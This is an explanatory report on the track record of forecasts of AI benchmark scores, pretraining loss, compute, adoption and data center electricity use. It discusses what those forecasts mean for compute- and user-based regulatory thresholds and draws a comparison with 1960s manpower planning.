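Most capability forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems given to each new model. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. After one year, the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was four times their prediction, a level they had not expected until about 2025. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They were close for video recognition and slightly too high for adversarial robustness, the ability of image classifiers to correctly classify deliberately altered pictures.

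The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. In 2025 the Institute scored four of the questions on AI progress. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. An AI reached gold in July 2025.

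Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey from around the end of 2024 and found the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and fairly close on most other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, which tests hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters for regulators because hacking is one of the abilities they worry about most.

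The most recent scoring of AI forecasts covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts, made in August 2025 for a Forecasting Research Institute panel, were higher than most but still far too low on two benchmarks.

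| Benchmark and target date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial robustness, June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey checked by Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 (same survey) | 60% | 72.6% |
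| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The two FrontierMath forecasts are hard to reconcile because Todd's was lower than the survey's, even though it came some months later and was for a date a year further off. A regulator who saw both in 2025 would have had little reason to prefer the one that turned out to be right.

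The survey's timing was lucky. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and some answered afterwards. The first group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024.

Todd blames part of the error on misreading benchmark curves. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On such a curve, the odds of solving a problem, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor each year. The FrontierMath record rose from 2% just before o3 to 40.7% a year later, which multiplied the odds by 34. The same pace would have given about 90% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have predicted about 55%. The starting point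 matters here as much as it did for OpenAI's compute trend and AlphaGo Zero.

### Errors of level, date and direction

The benchmark errors were in predicting the score on a given date. Forecasters have also misjudged when an event would happen, sometimes by decades. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

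Nearly all forecasters correctly predicted that scores would rise. Most were also right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

These misses count less against Todd's forecasting than their number suggests. Benchmark scores rise together when models improve, so half a dozen misses in the same 18 months are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Todd's forecasts also often fell between an older, slower trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024. That was a reasonable choice in early 2025, though it turned out to be wrong.

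Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolated benchmark trends implied. If Naam is right, someone who forecasts benchmark scores perfectly could still overestimate practical ability.

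Measurements of the most capable models are becoming unreliable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Because the top of the interval is about 13 times the bottom, a forecast of the model's time horizon can't be scored precisely.

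These tests provide little evidence about long-range forecasts, because their longest horizon is about four years. Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts in 2019 with horizons from six months to more than six years, but only 69 of 111 questions had a clear answer when Prieto (2023) reviewed them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

Current long-range forecasts are much later than the recent pace of progress might suggest. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a panel's forecasts of when AI will be able to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The milestone is much broader than any benchmark, and a single occupation where AI lagged would delay it, so the late dates could turn out right. But the superforecasters'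 record on narrower questions gives legislators little reason to plan around 2047.

### What compute does predict

Developers can forecast one property of a model before they train it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of

−ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

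Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, they found

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

No model can get its loss below *E*, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the data and the method. If a developer divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the gap between the loss and *E*.

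This works well enough for engineers to rely on. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction held because OpenAI trained the small models and the large one in the same way. A new method changes *A* and *B*, and the formula can't predict when someone will find one.

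### From loss to ability

A regulator can learn nothing specific about cyberattacks or biological weapons from a lower loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation; GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps; and a later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

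A smooth improvement can produce a sudden ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring like this. Their point helps forecasters who can measure the individual steps, but it helps much less with a dangerous task whose steps nobody has listed. The jump in completed attacks would also be real, even if accuracy on each step improved smoothly.

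Loss became less closely related to ability when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning after pretraining. In this stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that passed a check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

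The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

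### The break in 2026

OpenAI's record also shows how quickly a steady trend in loss can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models.

The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate but takes about 11 months at the new one. A careful forecast made in January 2026 by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong by the autumn.

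The scaling law alone would not produce such a break. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, loss should fall more slowly over time, because each year removes the same fraction of a shrinking gap. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a little to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up, and the new slope would be as poor a basis for a five-year forecast as the old one.

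The size of the break is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data.

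Epoch's capability index and METR's own show no matching break in early 2026. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes.

Capability also accelerated, but earlier than loss did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, dates OpenAI's acceleration to 2024 and a similar one at Anthropic to late 2025, with the rate of improvement roughly doubling each time. Because loss and capability sped up at different times, a forecaster could not have used the date of one acceleration to predict the date of the other.

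### Why the same compute buys more ability each year

Algorithmic progress is the most general reason. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an interval from 5 to 14 months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

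A more recent example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, after 82 improvements. Some of those improvements made the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, so they would not change training compute measured in FLOP. The model is also tiny, and improvements that help it may not help a large one.

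Distillation lets a developer transfer ability from a large model to a small one by training the small model on the large one's answers. In 2025 DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on the small model alone gave 47% on a mathematics competition, while training it on answers from the much larger R1 gave 72.6%. The small model's training compute does not include the compute used to train R1.

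Inference compute adds ability after training. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, one fifty-millionth of the European threshold. Users can also let a model try repeatedly. If it succeeds at a task 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognize, as when a program breaks into a computer.

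Such use is quickly becoming affordable. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. A user can therefore buy many more attempts for the same money. These figures are costs of running models and also reflect cheaper chips, so they cannot be used to measure the fall in training compute.

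Denain and Wu's figures imply that most research and development compute goes into work outside the final training run. Some of it is used for experiments that find ways to make the final run more productive. Two companies can therefore report equal training compute for models of very different ability, because one of them used far more compute on these experiments.

### What a fixed limit stops catching

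Suppose methods improve threefold a year and a certain dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. After *t* years, a developer can reach the same ability with

10^26 / 3^*t* FLOP

The requirement falls to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 10^25 after 2.1 years, and about 4 × 10^23 after five years. If a legislature set its threshold at 10^26 because of that ability, the threshold would still cover the newest and largest models, but within about two years it would miss developers who reached the same ability with a tenth of the compute.

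The tenfold fall takes 3.3 years if methods improve twofold a year, and 1.3 years if they improve sixfold.

To stay at the same level of ability, the limit would have to be divided by three each year, whereas to stay on the largest models it would have to be multiplied by five, at the recent growth rate of training compute. After five years the two limits would differ by a factor of about 760,000. Legislators therefore have to choose between these aims before any forecast of compute can help them. One argument for letting the limit lag behind ability is that defenders also improve, so an attack that was alarming in one year may be routine to stop five years later. This argument is more plausible for software flaws, which companies can patch, than for biological weapons.

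### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict abilities. Small models were also overtaking much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released the year before with more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, and that any government that uses compute thresholds should adjust them over time and combine them with other measures.

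The Llama example is weaker evidence about compute than about size. Meta trained the Llama model on 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Falcon is about 20 times larger, but by the usual formula it took only about five times as much compute to train. A fivefold gap that closes in a year is still too large for a threshold meant to last five years.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by arguing that compute only selects models for closer testing. This answers the complaint that large models are often harmless, because testing will show when a model is harmless, and the company will have lost only some time and money. But the complaint about small, dangerous models remains, because nobody is obliged to test a model that falls below the threshold.

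Recent models suggest that such misses are now common at 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that some of the Claude models below that level had advanced the frontier and that many had used far less compute. His statement also makes it less likely that undisclosed Claude models explain the gap between the four models publicly thought to exceed 10^26 FLOP and the two dozen or more that forecasters expected by now.

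Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed California's law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's report on McCandlish's statement, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

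If methods keep improving threefold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold restores the original coverage for only about two years. The cut would also bring in more harmless models, which is acceptable as long as the next stage of review takes little effort. The lower threshold may already be too high to catch some models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which may fall just below it.

Compute is still some evidence of capability. McCandlish calls it an important foundation of AI development, and Pachocki partly credits investment in compute for the 2026 acceleration. Hooker's criticism is strongest against a threshold that is never revised, and Heim and Koessler's defense depends on the threshold being revised. The European Commission can also designate an individual model that the threshold misses, without changing the threshold.

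## How well have forecasts of deployment and electricity use performed?

Forecasts of the adoption and electricity use of digital technology have been far too high in some cases and far too low in others. In 1999 two writers predicted that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity within a decade. They put the share at the time at 13%, but it was about 3%. In 2016 government researchers expected data centers' electricity use to stay almost flat until 2020, but by 2023 it had tripled from its 2014 level. These forecasts matter for AI rules because some thresholds are based on users, customers or revenue, and because electricity use is one of the few measures of AI deployment that outsiders can estimate.

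### Rules that count users and customers

The best-known user threshold is in the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU takes on extra duties once the European Commission designates it as "very large". Legislators reasoned that a service with that much reach can do disproportionate harm. According to the Commission, services must update their user figures at least every six months and have four months after designation to meet the extra duties. They lose the designation after a full year below the threshold.

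The figure of 45 million represents 10% of the EU's population. Under Article 33, if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, or about 22 million people, the European Commission must reset the figure to 10% of the new population, in whole millions. Legislators therefore didn't need to forecast the population, but they still had to guess how many services would reach one European in ten. They asked for an early review in case the figure needed changing, and the Commission reported on it in November 2025.

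The EU AI Act measures a model's reach by registered users, whereas the Digital Services Act counts active users. Annex XIII of the AI Act, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), includes a test of 10,000 registered business users and also lists the number of registered end-users, without giving a figure. A business with access to the model counts towards the 10,000 however rarely it uses the model. The 10,000 figure isn't tied to the number of businesses in the EU.

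### Users, revenue and investment

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. At that rate, a provider with 1,250 business customers would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10,000 in about two years.

Anyone who extended that growth for another year would have forecast about 2.3 billion weekly users by autumn 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across all its products. Google's Gemini app grew at a similar pace, from 650 million monthly users to 1 billion in the year to October 2026, according to figures from Google's parent company, Alphabet.

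Slowing growth is normal for a new product, because adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

*r* × (1 − *u*/*K*)

where *r* is the initial growth rate, *u* is the number of users so far and *K* is the number who will eventually join. When a tenth of them have joined, growth is still at 90% of its initial rate, and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential one. When half have joined, growth has fallen to half the initial rate. A forecaster looking at early data can measure *r* quite well but has almost no information about *K*. One slower year doesn't reveal *K* either, since a new use for the product can raise it.

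A single user can also keep spending more. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and projections, reported in April 2026 that major AI providers had tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in a year. A company whose revenue grows fivefold a year goes from $20 million to $500 million, the threshold in California and New York, in two years. At threefold growth, it takes almost three. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that by July.

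Investment has also grown quickly. The IEA estimated that global investment in data centers reached half a trillion dollars in 2024, nearly double the 2022 figure. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expected another 75% increase in 2026, which would bring it to at least $700 billion.

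### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999, during the internet boom, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by its columnist Peter Huber and the energy analyst Mark Mills (reproduced in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). Huber and Mills calculated that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8% of US electricity. They put the share for all computers and chips at 13% and thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within ten years.

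The 8% came from a report Mills wrote for the Greening Earth Society, which Lovins, an energy efficiency advocate, described as an arm of the coal industry. Mills listed the kinds of equipment connected with the internet and multiplied the number of devices by their power and hours of use. Jonathan Koomey and others at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research center, reviewed the list at the request of the Environmental Protection Agency. Their *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) cut the total from 295 TWh to 36 TWh.

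| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Corrected (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframe computers at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Servers for other websites | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 |
| Manufacturing the equipment | 29 | 6.0 |

Mills assumed that each mainframe and its cooling drew 250 kilowatts, roughly what one of the world's most powerful supercomputers needed. Koomey and colleagues estimated 19 kilowatts. For smaller servers, Mills started from a count of websites and assumed that each had its own server, although one server can host dozens. Mills also assumed that a PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when measurements suggested 200 at most. Reliance on manufacturers' ratings contributed to such errors, because a device's rated power is its maximum draw, and it typically uses a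 third to a half of that.

Mills defended the PC figure by arguing that 12 hours a week at 1,000 watts uses about as much electricity as 50 hours at 200 to 300 watts, and that many people left their computers on that long. Koomey and colleagues replied that people used PCs for many things besides the internet, so the extra hours did not belong in an estimate of internet use. Their own figures were preliminary, and they thought it was a mistake to separate out the internet's share at all, but *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) cites an independent study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little that supported their correction. Mills's 13% was about four times too high, and they found that he had reached it by adding five percentage points to the 8%, based on a misreading of one of Koomey's earlier papers.

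The forecast would have been implausible even if the starting figures had been right. Koomey and colleagues calculated what it would take for the share to rise from 13% in 1999 to 50% in 2010. If total demand grew as the US government expected, all other uses of electricity would have to fall by about a third, while the number of households rose 12% and industrial output 32%. If total demand grew 3.5% a year, in line with Mills's own expectations, other uses would still have to fall by more than 15%. There was also no sign of a surge in US electricity use, which had grown more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the previous four years, although the economy had grown faster.

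Few people who repeated the numbers seem to have made these checks. Koomey and colleagues found five investment bank reports and six news stories that cited the numbers with little or no indication that they were disputed, and a manufacturer of power generators considered changing its strategy. Bryce reported in *Interactive Week* that George W. Bush used the 8% figure during the 2000 presidential campaign to argue for more energy production. Huber and Mills later extended the time frame of their forecast, and IEEE Spectrum reported their projection as 30–50% in 20 years.

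According to Koomey's *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*, data centers used about 2% of US electricity and 1.3% of the world's that year. PCs and other devices add to that, but Arthur D. Little had forecast only 2% to 3.5% for all office and network equipment in 2010.

### Too high in 2007, too low in 2016

Researchers with much better data also made large errors. In 2007 a study that Koomey helped prepare projected that US data centers would double their electricity use between 2005 and 2010. *Data Center Energy Use is Moderating* (Miller, 2011) reported an increase of 36%, which Berkeley Lab later revised to 24%. Koomey's follow-up report, *Growth in Data Center Electricity use 2005 to 2010*, attributes much of the difference to a server forecast that was too high. The 2008 financial crisis reduced purchases, and virtualization meant that companies needed fewer servers,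 since five that were each busy 10% of the time could be replaced by one that was busy half the time.

Koomey reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that the energy needed for a given amount of computing fell by about 20% a year worldwide between 2010 and 2018. At that rate, data centers could do six times as much computing with the same electricity after eight years.

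Berkeley Lab (2016) extended this trend in its next national study. It estimated that US data centers had used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected growth of only 4% by 2020, to about 73 TWh. Even its scenarios without further efficiency measures did not include the rise of AI. The laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that use had reached 76 TWh by 2018 and 176 TWh by 2023.

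The 2018 figure makes the old projection look more accurate than it was. Berkeley Lab has since lowered its estimate for 2014 from 70 TWh to 58 TWh, so use grew 31% in the four years to 2018, whereas the old projection had implied 4% growth over six years. The starting figure was too high and the growth rate too low, and for a while the two errors nearly cancelled out. Long-range extrapolation caused part of the first error. Shehabi and colleagues explain that the 2016 study assumed the power of high-end servers would keep rising by a fixed percentage a year, which gave wattages that no manufacturer ever reached.

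In 1999 Mills wrote that "efficiency gains will be overwhelmed by sheer growth". Growth did outpace efficiency at first, and US data centers' electricity use rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005 and by another 24% by 2010. It then stayed almost level until about 2017, when servers with AI chips became numerous enough to affect the national total. In 2016 forecasters could cite several years of flat use as a reason to trust efficiency, but they could not tell from those years when growth would outpace efficiency again.

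### Current forecasts of data center electricity

Berkeley Lab and the IEA both build their forecasts mainly from expected shipments of servers. The table gives their main figures.

| Forecast | Area and year | Central figure (TWh) | Range (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | US, 2028 | None | 325–580 |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | US, 2028 | 464 | Not given |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | US, 2030 | 649 | 521–843 |
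| IEA, April 2025 | World, 2030 | 945 | Not given |
| IEA, April 2026 | World, 2030 | 950 | Not given |
| IEA, April 2025 | World, 2035 | About 1,200 | 700 to over 1,700 |

The June 2026 figures come from Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They estimate how many servers will be running, multiply by average power, and add the electricity for cooling and other equipment. A server's average power is

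operating power × *U* + idle power × (1 − *U*)

where *U* is its utilization, roughly the share of the time it is working. For servers that answer users' requests, Smith and colleagues assume 20% utilization in 2030 and idle power at 20% of the rated maximum. If they raise both to 30%, the forecast for 2030 rises from 649 TWh to 782. The difference of 133 TWh is more than all US data centers used in 2018, and it depends on two quantities for which the industry has published hardly any measurements. The 2024 report had assumed 40% utilization for such servers, and the laboratory halved the figure after talking to industry experts.

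The supply of chips is also uncertain. Since the 2024 report, market analysts have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their forecasts of revenue from them, because buyers are choosing fewer, more powerful chips. Multiplying the old number of chips by the power of the new ones would give far too high a total.

The early results are mixed but not bad. Berkeley Lab now estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of its earlier range, and its new central estimate for 2028 is near the middle of the old range. The IEA reports that worldwide data center use grew 17% in 2025, from 415 TWh to 485 TWh, matching its projection, though this tests only one year of the forecast.

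The two organizations disagree much more about 2030. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that US data centers would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, for a total of roughly 430 TWh. Berkeley Lab's central figure is 50% higher. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments.

The IEA's range for 2035 reflects uncertainty about adoption and efficiency. In the lowest case, companies adopt AI more slowly than expected and efficiency gains stop the growth in electricity use after 2030. In the highest case, adoption is faster and supply problems ease. The agency reported in 2026 that the energy needed for a given AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year. But generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so total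 electricity use also depends on what people ask AI to do.

### Planned data centers are not a forecast

Some forecasters base their forecasts on the data centers that developers say they will build, which can exaggerate demand. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) reports that 140 proposed data centers in the UK could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. The IEA does not expect developers to complete every project in the growing global pipeline.

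Combined forecasts can also count a project more than once. If a developer asks three electricity companies for a connection before choosing one, all three may include the project in their forecasts. Shehabi and colleagues report that Microsoft objected to a similar practice at Georgia Power, which had counted demand from projects that had not yet chosen it as their supplier. Utilities' demand forecasts have consistently been too high.

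Even a finished data center rarely uses all the power it has requested. Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50% of connection capacity, because operators need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. At 50% use, 649 TWh a year requires 148 gigawatts of connections. An analyst who assumed that data centers used all 148 gigawatts would forecast about 1,300 TWh, twice the right amount. Mills made much the same mistake with rated power in 1999.

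Forecasters can avoid some of this by counting equipment that buyers have already ordered, but orders don't extend far ahead. Smith and colleagues consider chip shipment forecasts especially uncertain beyond six months to two years, the usual horizon for orders. Smith (2025), presenting the earlier Berkeley Lab report, said orders and construction under way could support forecasts of total electricity use for three to four years, and anything longer was much more speculative. If a threshold has to last five years or more, nobody has yet ordered most of the servers that will matter in its final year.

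## Why did manpower planning forecasts fail?

In the 1960s many governments practised manpower planning. They tried to forecast how many engineers, teachers and technicians their economies would need ten or fifteen years later, so that they could build the right schools. When researchers later checked forecasts, they found that the figures were often tolerable for broad groups of workers but poor for particular occupations, which planners needed to decide what to teach. The forecasters had assumed that a given output would always require the same number of workers, but employers, students and wages kept changing that number. An AI regulator that plans its staffing by multiplying expected cases by hours per case is doing the same kind of calculation.

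### From target output to school places

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics developed the method, known as the manpower requirements approach, in the 1950s. According to *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries* (Hughes, 1994), the economist Herbert Parnes adapted it in 1962 for the Mediterranean Regional Project. In this project, the OECD worked with Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia to plan their education systems for 1960 to 1975.

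Willems (1996), in *Manpower Forecasting and Modelling Replacement Demand*, lists eight steps in Parnes's method, which come down to this:

1. Set a target for each sector's output in the final year.
2. Divide it by the expected output per worker to get the number of workers.
3. Split the workers among occupations.
4. Work out how many people in each occupation need each kind of education.
5. Subtract the qualified people the country will have anyway, allowing for deaths and retirements.
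6. Turn the gap into enrollments, and then into teachers, buildings and budgets.

For one occupation in one sector, the first four steps amount to a single multiplication:

graduates needed = output × (workers ÷ output) × (occupation's share of workers) × (share of them needing a degree)

Planners added up the results for all sectors and occupations. They could estimate the occupational shares by extending past trends, or by copying those of a richer country or a more modern firm, assuming their own industry would come to resemble it. For teachers and doctors they could use a set ratio, such as pupils per teacher. For the last term, the mix of education within each occupation, Parnes suggested using the existing mix, and admitted that this treated it as the best one.

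Parnes used "manpower requirement" to mean the workforce a country must have if it is to reach its target, and called this "more a technological than an economic" concept. The requirement is therefore a projection, and Parnes did not claim that it predicted the labor market. But a ministry that builds engineering schools because of it is relying on the output and all the ratios to turn out roughly as assumed.

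### How modest errors multiply

Suppose a country plans for an electrical industry with an output of $10 billion in 15 years' time, and each assumption turns out 10% too high.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Workers per $1 million of output | 20 | 18 |
| Workers | 200,000 | 162,000 |
| Engineers as a share of workers | 5% | 4.5% |
| Engineers | 10,000 | 7,290 |
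| Share of engineers who need a degree | 80% | 72% |
| Graduate engineers needed | 8,000 | 5,249 |
| Graduate engineers available anyway | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Gap for new schools to fill | 3,000 | 249 |

The four errors together reduce the number of graduates needed by 34%. The gap shrinks much more, to a twelfth of its forecast size, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Schools built to fill the original gap would train about 2,750 engineers for jobs that would not exist.

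All four errors are unlikely to be in the same direction. If two assumptions were 10% too high and two were about 10% too low, the errors would nearly cancel out. But if the errors are independent and each is typically about 10%, the estimate of graduates needed will typically be off by about 20%, or 1,600 people, which is more than half the gap the planners wanted to fill.

### What the evaluations found

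Hughes (1993), in *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries*, collected results for several American and Canadian forecasts.

| Forecast | Occupations or groups | Average error | Share within 10% | Range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1960–75 | 76 | 21% | 29% | −43% to +136% |
| US, 1960–75 | 9 | 6% | 89% | −7% to +10% |
| US, 1970–80 | 64 | 22% | 38% | −47% to +89% |
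| US, 1970–80 | 9 | 7% | 67% | −17% to +1% |
| Canada, 1961–71 | 12 | 10% | 58% | −46% to +15% |
| Canada, 1967–75 | 12 | 12% | 42% | −40% to +14% |
| Canada, 1974–81 | 10 | 13% | 70% | −43% to +10% |

Hughes judged the forecasts for broad groups satisfactory and saw room for improvement in the forecasts for detailed occupations. But planners need the detailed forecasts, because schools train people for specific occupations such as civil engineering or chemistry. At that level the typical error was about a fifth.

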